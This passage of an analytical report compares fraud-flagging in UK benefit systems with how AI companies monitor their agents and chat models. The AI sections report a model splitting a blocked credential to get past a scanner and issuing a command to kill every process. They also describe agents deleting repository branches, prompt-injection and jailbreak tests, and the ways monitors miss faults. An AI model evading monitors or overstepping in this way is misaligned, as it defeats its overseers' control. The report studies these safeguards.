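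That left 3,656 enquiries. In each one, HMRC immediately suspended payments and asked for proof of residence. It concluded that 2,245 claimants (61%) were ineligible and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

The payroll check was a second screen, which was badly needed because the travel data was unreliable. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so someone who cancels at the last minute appears to have left. The pilot also used only flight data, so someone who flew out and returned by ferry appeared to still be abroad. HMRC knew about these gaps, and the Home Office had advised that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

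Because the 200,000 claimants were a random sample, HMRC could scale up the results. It had found about 1.1% of them ineligible, equivalent to about 77,000 of the 6.9 million families. HMRC forecast a similar number, 75,000 ineligible claims over five years, with gross savings of £366 million and a return of £14 for every £1 spent. But the forecast assumed that the national check would work like the pilot.

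### What changed in the rollout

HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of tax credit investigations, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and the payroll check was too difficult for them. HMRC therefore moved the check to the end of the enquiry, long after the payments had stopped. It also wrote a new 14-page letter, with more than 70 questions, for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, and did not test it.

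The third change, which HMRC had not planned, was that the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before. Like the manager in the earlier example who watched only the length of the queue, HMRC could not tell from the number of flags that their quality might have changed.

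Operational staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official was responsible for the exercise and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these decisions.

HMRC also expanded the check before it had many results. It started in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week. By the second week of September it had opened about 2,000, and about 1,750 of those were still open. Over the next six weeks it raised the number of new enquiries from 268 a week to 5,240. Claimants had a month to reply, and by the time the first people in this expansion reached their deadline, HMRC had opened more than 13,000 enquiries. At the end of October it stopped opening new ones. By then it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

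The Northern Ireland cases show how HMRC could have learned more from the pilot. Someone who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin appeared never to have returned, because nobody records travellers at the land border. HMRC's chief executive told MPs in a letter that 744 (90%) of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants in the rollout were eligible (Marks, 2026). *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) quotes another HMRC official who thought the pilot had been too small to reveal the problem, since it had probably covered only 140 cases in Northern Ireland.

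But 140 cases would have been plenty. At the pilot's overall rate, about 64 of them would have been eligible or still in UK work. At a true rate of 90%, about 126 would have been, a difference far too large to be chance. HMRC needed to break down its results by region more than it needed a bigger pilot.

### Why fewer flags were right

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check removed.

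| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing payroll check does not explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both columns of the table include the people whom that check removed, whether HMRC removed them early or late. Moving the check mainly affected who suffered. HMRC stopped payments to 5,327 people and then restored them using records it had held all along.

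The five-year search is a better explanation for the fall, because it covered more old trips that the Home Office could misread. Some enquiries concerned absences from before the child was born. HMRC's explanation is that from late October it let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without any documents, and gave them the benefit of the doubt in its simplified payroll check. If some of those people had moved abroad, more than 38% of the flags were right.

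Both explanations are plausible, and the published figures cannot separate them. HMRC could test them by asking for documents from a random sample of the people who confirmed by phone.

### Three ways to count the mistakes

In January 2026, Marks told MPs that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or 71%, had got their payments back by the end of December. The National Audit Office later put the share who were eligible or had been cleared by the payroll check at 59%. By July the figure in Marks's letter was about 61%.

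The 71% counts payments that HMRC had restarted, some of them too generously, so it is not really an error rate. About 6,700 claimants were still without their money at the end of December, but HMRC eventually ruled about 9,300 ineligible. Unless the two counts cover different people, at least 2,500 claimants got their payments back and then lost them again.

The measured share of ineligible cases also depends on the date of the count. Of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of October, 19% were ineligible. The share was 8% in December, 41% in February and 39% in July. Eligible people had answered quickly, and the late payroll check cleared thousands of them in November. Most of the decisions against claimants came in January and February. In December, a critic could have said accurately that 92% of completed enquiries had found nothing wrong, but the figure would have been very misleading.

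Non-response also affects the figures, because HMRC ends the payments of people who don't reply and counts them as ineligible. Dunton reports that in 5,600 cases open at the end of December, claimants had not responded to letters, calls or other contacts, and HMRC deemed them to have left the country. If none of them replied later, they make up about 60% of the 9,300 ineligible claimants.

Failure to reply is better evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Australia or the Netherlands. Someone who has emigrated is unlikely to answer a letter sent to an old British address, whereas a family still living there has good reason to phone when the money stops. Relatively few people contested the decisions, and by April HMRC had reopened 507 cases at the claimant's request. But some families who did not reply will have moved within Britain or been unable to cope with the form. If a fifth of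 the 5,600 were eligible, the share of ineligible claimants would fall from 39% to about 34%. The pilot's 61% has the same weakness, because HMRC also stopped paying people who did not reply during the pilot.

### Savings, and what the suspensions added

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. Both figures equal about £6,300 per ineligible claim, so the shortfall came from finding fewer ineligible claims than expected.

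However, HMRC suspended payments to about 14,400 eligible claimants. It backdated the money and had finished 76% of these enquiries by mid-November, but it could not calculate the average wait. It handled more than 22,500 calls. Some parents told newspapers about the sudden loss of income and the stress of collecting bank statements and medical records. HMRC points out that it has paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. That figure is a poor measure of the harm, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything.

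The £60 million saving is a good reason to use the data, but HMRC could have saved nearly all of it without suspending anyone first. At 2026–27 rates, four more weeks of Child Benefit for 9,300 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1.0 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two. That is less than 3% of the savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. The calculation leaves out one advantage of suspension, which is that people reply faster when their money has stopped.

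Under the rule for acting without a review, the pilot's 61% precision seems too low to justify immediate suspension, though HMRC thought it was enough. Suspending an ineligible claimant with one child for four weeks saves £108. At 61% precision, immediate suspension is worthwhile only if the harm to an eligible claimant is below about £170, and at 39% only if it is below about £70. An eligible family that is suspended goes without the same £108 for at least a month, and then has to prove where it lives.

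### The cautious relaunch

HMRC restarted the check in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new enquiries a week, which it raised to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case. Claimants now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments, and HMRC again does the payroll check first. The Home Office search includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so it must have gone well beyond 100 a week.

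Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by that date were ineligible, which Marks compares with 39% in the first rollout. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first rollout's cases included 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared late, and the new process removes such people before opening an enquiry. Without them, the figure for the first rollout would also be about half. So there is no sign yet that the other improvements have made the flags more accurate. It is early to judge, though, because eligible cases closed first in the first rollout, and if that happens again, the final share of ineligible claimants will be higher.

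Marks expects the savings to fall short of the original forecast. HMRC is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference, this time with a safeguard against absences that predate the claim. Trying this on a random sample first would be wise.

### A control group for Universal Credit advances

HMRC never investigated claimants whom the travel data had not flagged. DWP, by contrast, says it sends reviewers a random sample of the requests for Universal Credit advances that its model rates as low-risk, mixed with a random sample of high-risk ones. The reviewers see no risk rating and are not told that a model sent them the case. In 2024–25, they judged high-risk requests fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in the mixed sample.

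This is a good design, since the score cannot sway the verdicts that DWP uses to judge the model. The ratio also stays the same even if reviewers miss a third of the frauds in both groups, but it shrinks if they wrongly decline some sound requests in both groups. Suppose 20% of high-risk requests and 5% of all requests are fraudulent, a ratio of 4. If reviewers catch every fraud but also decline one sound request in 20, the decline rates are 24% and 9.75%, and the ratio falls to about 2.5.

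DWP's ratio of 2.9 is puzzling because DWP says it combines the two samples "in equal proportions". If that means half and half, the ratio could never exceed 2, because the mixed sample would contain at least half as much fraud as the high-risk group. DWP may have weighted the results, or it may have meant that it samples the same fraction of each group. Either would make the mixed sample representative of all requests, and 2.9 would be the model's advantage over choosing at random.

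DWP doesn't publish the model's precision, the share of its flags that are right, and the ratio alone isn't enough to calculate it. DWP estimates that fraud and error account for between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it pays in advances, or at most 7.5%. About 22% of the model's flags would be right if 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, and about 3% if 1% were. For comparison, the monitor in the running example is about 12 times as good as random selection at a base rate of 2%.

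The control group cannot reveal errors that the model shares with its reviewers. According to DWP's redacted data protection assessment, the department trained the model on older claims that fraud investigators had already judged. If investigators and reviewers share a bias, the reviewers' verdicts will seem to confirm the model's flags, as could have happened in the Netherlands. Hiding the model's score from reviewers does not prevent this, because they can see many of the same claim details that the model uses.

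### Seven thousand rejections

Schofield (2025) wrote to MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that reviewers had rejected about 7,000 of the requests flagged by the model over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. That is at most about £700 per rejection. Trendall (2026) calculates in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the rejections amount to less than 0.2% of advances. DWP would not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model.

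The number of honest applicants the model delayed depends on its precision, which is unknown. If precision was 22%, about 2,300 rejections a year would imply that some 8,000 sound requests were also sent to reviewers. At 3%, that number would be nearly 80,000. A median delay of one day is a small harm to each applicant, but £1.6 million a year is also a small saving for a department of DWP's size.

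DWP argues that its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud than the model has caught. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 suspected fraudulent advances over 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. DWP's latest estimate is at most £60 million a year, and it credits the model with contributing to the fall. Fraudsters may well have given up after too many refusals. But comparison with the control group can't measure this deterrence, because it would reduce fraud in both groups.

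The application process also changed. Before the pandemic, every applicant for an advance had to see a caseworker, and DWP's data protection assessment attributes a spike in fraud to the loss of those meetings. Schofield acknowledged that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of requests are fraudulent. DWP could get a rough estimate from its existing control group. The figures given here predate DWP's July 2026 assessment of the model's effectiveness in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which MPs published in September.

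### Who the model flags

DWP also compared how often the model flags different groups and how often those flags are right. In the next table, a value of 1 means a group has the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
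| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For people over 65, the chance of a flag was 49 times as high, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP regards a result as good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This is a poor test, because the model passes it for couples even though a flag on a couple is only a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person. The model flags couples less often than single people, but apparently still flags far too many of them.

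The result for non-UK nationals fails DWP's test but is harder to interpret. Flags on them are correct about as often as flags on UK nationals, as one would expect from an accurate model if more of the requests in their names were fraudulent. (DWP stresses that fraudsters lie about who they are, so this would not mean that foreigners commit more fraud.) Even then, the model would delay honest foreign applicants more than twice as often as honest British ones. And if reviewers are more suspicious of foreigners, the flags only appear equally accurate. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is clearer, because the model flags them more often and is right less often. DWP has promised to retrain the model.

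In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, reports that it looked at classified material and was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. It took no further action. However, as with the Dutch model, other indicators can have much the same effect as nationality.

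DWP could not check for bias by race, sex or disability, because too few of the flagged applicants had answered its equality questions. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

### Whether reviewers should see the score

Hiding the score from reviewers makes the comparison with the control group fair. It also makes their verdicts more useful as training data, because the model's score has not influenced them. The mixture of cases helps keep the score hidden, since reviewers who received only high-risk requests would soon work out that every request was suspect.

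The drawback is that a reviewer without a score may also not know what to look for. Dutch reviewers had neither a score nor a reason, and checked each application against the rules in general. HMRC's staff knew why they were writing to a claimant, but still sent out 70 questions.

It helps to separate the score from the reasons for it. A reviewer can learn from a score of 0.9 how suspicious to be, but not what to check. A note that the applicant's bank account appears on three other claims gives the reviewer something to verify. The note can also prejudice the reviewer, but less so if every case has one. A department could attach the most unusual details of each request to the file, for control cases as well as flagged ones, and keep the score hidden.

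How much reviewers need to know why a case was sent to them depends on the work. Deciding on an advance appears to be a fairly quick and standard check, since the median delay is one day, so hiding everything from the reviewer probably does little harm. But someone reviewing a claimant's whole financial history without a reason must either ask for everything, which burdens honest people, or look at only part of the file and perhaps miss the fault.

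### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, describes a pilot of Smart Check from April to July 2023. This model labelled welfare applications as worth investigating or not, a decision that caseworkers had previously made themselves. It used 15 data points about matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, and it showed staff which of them had led to the label.

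Three employees then handled each flagged application. One decided whether it deserved an investigation, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions to discourage them from trusting the model too much. Unflagged applications went through the normal process, and a caseworker who was suspicious could still send one for investigation.

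The register entry lists the advantages the city expected from the pilot. According to the entry, the model was better than employees at picking out applications to investigate, would reduce the number of people investigated unnecessarily, and treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth. The city stopped using Smart Check in September 2023, but the entry, last changed two years later, still lists these advantages without giving the pilot's results or the reason for stopping.

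The city had trained the model on historical data, which are a weak basis for claims like these because nobody knows what caseworkers would have found in the applications they did not investigate (the selective labels problem). Testing the model on new applications was therefore the right next step, and it was sensible to let an employee reject a flag before the applicant faced an investigation.

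### What the three designs can prove

| Question | HMRC's pilot | DWP's control group | Amsterdam's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often are flags right? | Yes, if silence counts as proof | Yes, but DWP does not publish the figure | Yes, from the investigations |
| Is the monitor better than random choice? | Not tested directly | Yes, 2.9 times | No random group described |
| How many faults does it miss? | No | Yes, from the low-risk sample | Only those that caseworkers spot |
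| Is it better than the existing method? | Only roughly, against HMRC's other checks | No | Yes, with the right comparison |

Amsterdam asked whether a model would select cases better than its existing method, which is the most useful question for an agency that already has a way of choosing cases. A good way to answer it is to have a caseworker and the model assess every application independently, then investigate every case that either selects. This is better than comparing the number of investigations before and after the change, because applicants may differ from one season to the next. The results from cases that only one of them selected show which selects better. Investigating a small random sample of the cases that neither selected would show what both had missed.

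DWP's design has the advantage of running continuously. HMRC measured its process once, changed it, and still relied on the old results. A continuing comparison would have caught the mistake. If HMRC had used the pilot's procedure for a random tenth of the first 2,000 cases in the rollout, its experienced staff would have had only 200 payroll checks to do. Before writing to another 20,000 people, HMRC would have learned from those checks how many people the new procedure was suspending needlessly.

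DWP now has a chance to combine these methods. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals were upheld. The minister's written answer, on UK Parliament's website, said that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", but gave none of the figures. The two statements can both be true because these reviews check whether a claim is correct, even when nobody suspects fraud.

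DWP already directs these reviews at claims it considers likely to be wrong, so to be justified, the new model has to do better than that method, not just random selection. The comparison has to use reviewers who don't know which method selected each claim.

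## What AI companies report about monitoring their models

Most figures on AI monitoring come from the companies that run the monitors, and those companies choose what to publish, whereas most figures on benefit systems came from auditors, regulators and public inquiries. OpenAI has described how it organises monitoring of its internal agents. Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor that decides which actions its coding agent may take, with enough detail for readers to follow a flag from start to finish.

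### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's October 2026 account of the layers between activation probes and a human response lists three ways the company checks the system. It runs the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. The audits of current traffic most resemble the random audits described earlier, provided they include sessions that no layer has flagged.

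A quick check may not be enough, because misconduct can consist of steps that each look harmless. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model trained to work on one problem for very long periods. When a scanner blocked a login credential the model was trying to use, the model split the credential into two pieces and joined them later. A monitor that checked each command separately might have allowed them all. OpenAI suspended access to the model and added the monitor described earlier, which reads the whole session and can pause it.

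To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, though OpenAI gave no rates. It rated everything they missed as low severity, but those ratings are open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out and did no damage, but the monitor's failure to catch it was still important.

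OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This is reassuring only if its monitoring would have caught any. Rein and Kaufman reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that outside testers found gaps in the company's internal monitoring as it stood in July.

OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead even before anyone reads a flag, according to the company's own August estimate (Constantin, 2026).

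OpenAI also publishes some of what it finds. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The reports show that real faults occur, but they are not a count of correct flags, so they cannot be used to calculate the monitoring's precision.

### How a flag moves through Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company worried that many users had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a monitor approves or refuses the requests instead.

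Anthropic designed the monitor mainly for honest mistakes and what it calls overeager behaviour, when an agent does more than the user wanted. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. The monitor blocks actions that go too far whatever the agent's motive, so it doesn't have to distinguish error from bad intent, as a benefit agency must before alleging fraud.

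An action passes through up to five steps.

1. Claude Code allows actions on a fixed list of safe ones, such as reading and searching files. It also allows edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo.
2. For anything else, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the same model looks at the same text again and reasons step by step before deciding.
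4. If it still decides to block, the action does not run. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user present, it ends the session.

Anthropic doesn't show the monitor the agent's explanations, because the agent might use them to persuade it to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic tried including them, along with the results of the agent's commands, the monitor did worse on overeager actions.

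Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 simulated attempts to send private data outside. The next table gives the results per 100 actions for each of the two sets of dangerous actions.

| | 10,000 harmless actions | 100 real overeager actions | 100 simulated data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first stage | 850 | 93 | 98 |
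| Still flagged after the second | 40 | 83 | 94 |

If Anthropic had used only the first stage, it would have blocked one harmless action in 12. The second stage clears 95% of these false flags, but also about 11% of the correct flags on real overeager actions. The second stage's slow reasoning is needed for only about 9% of the actions that the monitor checks, and it takes less computation because the model can reuse most of its work from the first reading.

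The same model processes the same text in both stages, so the stages are not independent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

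Blocking an AI agent's action without human review is much easier to justify than stopping a benefit without it. After a false block, the agent usually only has to try again, while a correct block may prevent the loss of a database. If one in 1,000 checked actions were dangerous, about 17% of blocks would be correct at the published error rates for real overeager actions. Blocking would still be worthwhile on average if a correct block prevented at least five times as much harm as a false one caused.

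The limits of three blocks in a row and 20 in total are a second threshold, which sets when a person is interrupted. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless things would collect 20 false blocks after about 5,000 checked actions, on average. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, but an agent that keeps retrying an action the monitor has wrongly blocked could reach that limit quickly.

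### Why test results do not give live precision

The 17% miss rate for real overeager actions comes from only 52 cases. If the monitor missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. Like other selectively labelled data, it leaves out cases that were never labelled, here the dangerous actions nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher.

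The monitor missed real overeager actions about three times as often as simulated data leaks. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the two sets also contain different kinds of fault. Sending a password to an unknown website is suspicious in almost any session, whereas deleting a branch may be what the user wanted. A company that tested only the simulated leaks would have greatly overestimated how well its monitor worked.

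Later tests have the same limitation. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the monitor. The monitor also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so the gain did not come just from fitting it to examples Anthropic had seen. But Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

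Precision also depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic does not report in either account of auto mode. At the error rates for real overeager actions, about 68% of blocks would be correct if one checked action in 100 were dangerous, but only 2% if one in 10,000 were.

Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, and it calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But false flags alone could produce that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, 10% of entirely harmless sessions would include a block if each session had about 26 checked actions. Gusto's sessions may be shorter, or its false positive rate lower, but the share of sessions with a block doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. To find that out, someone would have to read a random sample of them and judge each one.

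Another test shows how easy it is to credit a monitor for attacks that the model would have resisted without it. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to try 72 attacks ten times each. In each attack, material that the agent read contained instructions meant to hijack it. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without it, which is about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts. Because so few attacks succeeded without auto mode, the test could show almost nothing about how much auto mode helped.

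The test was more informative about Auto-review, the equivalent mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time without restrictions and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses this problem and whether test results hold in real use. It treats monitoring during training and deployment as a separate source of evidence. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes one way to use live data. A model checks users' responses for signs that something went wrong, then tries to explain it. This can reveal faults that no tester had thought of, but only if users notice them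 and react.

### Whether people would catch more

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. These commands were planted test cases, like the mammograms that Evans and colleagues added to a hospital's workload. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

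The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands. That small gain would have required a great many interruptions.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate in ordinary use, which had reached 97% by August 2026. Most requests in ordinary use are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

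The study probably exaggerates the monitor's advantage over a developer working on something important. The testers were not using their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the monitor's most common mistake on real overeager actions was to misjudge what the user had agreed to. Users know what they agreed to, so a careful user could catch some actions that the monitor wrongly allows. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on critical systems.

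But users often don't review commands carefully anyway. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Vorwerck (2026) adds in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when agents work for hours or several run at once.

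People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of this difference must arise because a plan contains more to disagree with, but the difference still suggests that a company might get more from its users' attention by asking them fewer questions.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from users who had agreed to the use of their data. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

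This is the closest either account of auto mode comes to reporting precision in live use, although a flag could also have been right about something less serious. It is a weak comparison of the two modes because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The shares also depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. If 1,000 flagged manual sessions included 63 harmful ones and 2,625 flagged auto sessions also included 63, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same in each mode. Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions in each mode to rule this out.

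### Screening chats for misuse

Anthropic uses another two-stage monitor to stop jailbreaks, users' attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first version, which reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests made up of attacks. The company found no statistically significant increase in refusals on live traffic from its chat service, where attacks are presumably rare.

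The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), checks each response in the context of the conversation, whereas the older version checked outputs in isolation. An activation probe first screens every exchange, which takes little extra computation because the probe uses numbers that Claude already computes. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines it. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation required.

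According to a summary by the United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final false positive rate on live traffic is 0.05%, down from 0.38% for the earlier system. At these rates, roughly 55,000 out of a million harmless exchanges would get a second look, and 500 would be mistakenly refused.

The final score combines both stages, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, so a strong signal from the probe still counts when the classifier's score is lower. In Claude Code, the second stage simply overrules the first. A probe and a small classifier together did better than a larger classifier alone. This suggests that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, which is plausible because the probe uses Claude's internal state and the classifier uses the text.

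Even with a false positive rate as low as 0.05%, many refusals could be wrong. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real jailbreak attempt and the system caught 95% of these attempts, a million exchanges would produce 95 correct refusals and 500 mistaken ones, a precision of 16%.

### Published figures compared

The next table compares the two Anthropic systems with the monitor for long-running agents that OpenAI described in July 2026. "Undisclosed" means the company gives no figure for that monitor in the accounts discussed here.

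| | Claude Code auto mode | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | OpenAI's monitor, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One action | One exchange in a chat | A whole session |
| Flagged by the first stage | 8.5% of harmless actions | About 5.5% of all exchanges | Undisclosed |
| False positive rate at the end | 0.4%, from 10,000 staff actions | 0.05%, from live traffic | Undisclosed |
| Faults missed in tests | 17% of 52 real actions, 5.7% of 1,000 simulated leaks | 4.4% of jailbreaks, for the earlier version | Undisclosed, but all of low severity |
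| What happens to a flag | The agent tries another way | Claude refuses | The session can pause |
| When a person sees it | After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, share undisclosed | Not before the refusal | When the session pauses, number undisclosed |

The false positive rates can't be used to rank the monitors, because a monitor may judge each action or a whole session. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, so a rate of 0.4% per action can mean several false flags per session. A monitor that judges each session once could have a much higher rate and still interrupt the user less often.

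The table leaves out Anthropic's two searches of stored transcripts, described earlier. The search of contractor chats flagged about nine in a million. A few people could have read all those flags, though staff read 8% of them. In the much larger search for incidents, even a second screen that cleared 99% of the flags would have left 92,000 flags.

In Claude Code and in OpenAI's July system, the first person to see a flag is usually the user. Users have an advantage over benefit examiners because they know what the agent was supposed to do, but they also want the work finished and may know little about the risk. If users resumed paused sessions as readily as they approve commands, OpenAI's monitor could flag the right sessions and still achieve very little. Users may check pauses more carefully than commands, as they seem to do with plans, because pauses are less frequent. OpenAI did not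 say how often users resumed a session or how often resuming was the right decision.

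## Setting thresholds and review budgets for monitors of AI agents

AI companies do not publish enough figures for anyone to calculate what share of harmful sessions their reviewers find. An invented example can show which of the missing figures matter most, and what would happen if a company that runs AI agents made the same mistakes as the benefit agencies.

### A million sessions a day

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A trusted monitor checks every session and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. Staff can review 100 sessions a day. The company then adds a second screen, which keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

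| Reviewers choose 100 sessions at random from | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful sessions found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001 |
| The monitor's flags | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.18 |
| Flags left by the second screen | 8.1 | about 100 | 7.5 |

Without the second screen, reviewers find about one in 55 harmful sessions, or one every five or six days. Doubling the staff would raise the number found per day from 0.18 to 0.36, and a monitor with perfect recall would raise it only to 0.20. To find 7.5 a day, the company would need to review about 4,200 of the monitor's flags a day, chosen at random. The second screen helps this much because it removes 4,900 false flags and, on average, less than one correct flag.

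Reading the highest-scoring flags first would also help. If the scores followed bell curves, as in the benefit example, the top 100 flags would include about 5.5 harmful sessions. But this estimate depends on the shape of the curves among the top 0.01% of sessions, where a company has very little data. And if a monitor gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, thousands of sessions might tie for the top score.

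Published tests often give little information about how monitors perform at such a strict threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by their recall at a false positive rate of up to 10%. That limit is reasonable for a comparison on about 6,200 transcripts, but in this example it would allow 100,000 false flags a day. The monitor with the highest recall at 10% also may not be the best choice at 0.5%.

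### When both screens make the same mistakes

The figure of 7.5 assumes that the two screens make their mistakes independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If F₁ and F₂ are the two screens' false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between their false flags, the share of harmless sessions that both flag is

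F₁F₂ + ρ√(F₁(1 − F₁) × F₂(1 − F₂))

The next table applies this to the example, with rates of 0.5% and 2%.

| Correlation | False flags left per day | Harmful sessions found by 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 594 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,087 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 2,568 | 0.31 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the number of harmful sessions found by 90%, because the second screen keeps about 22% of the first monitor's false flags instead of 2%. This could easily happen if one false flag in five came from legitimate security work that looks like an attack to both models. If the screens also missed the same harmful sessions, up to 9 of them would remain flagged instead of 8.1, which would offset little of the loss.

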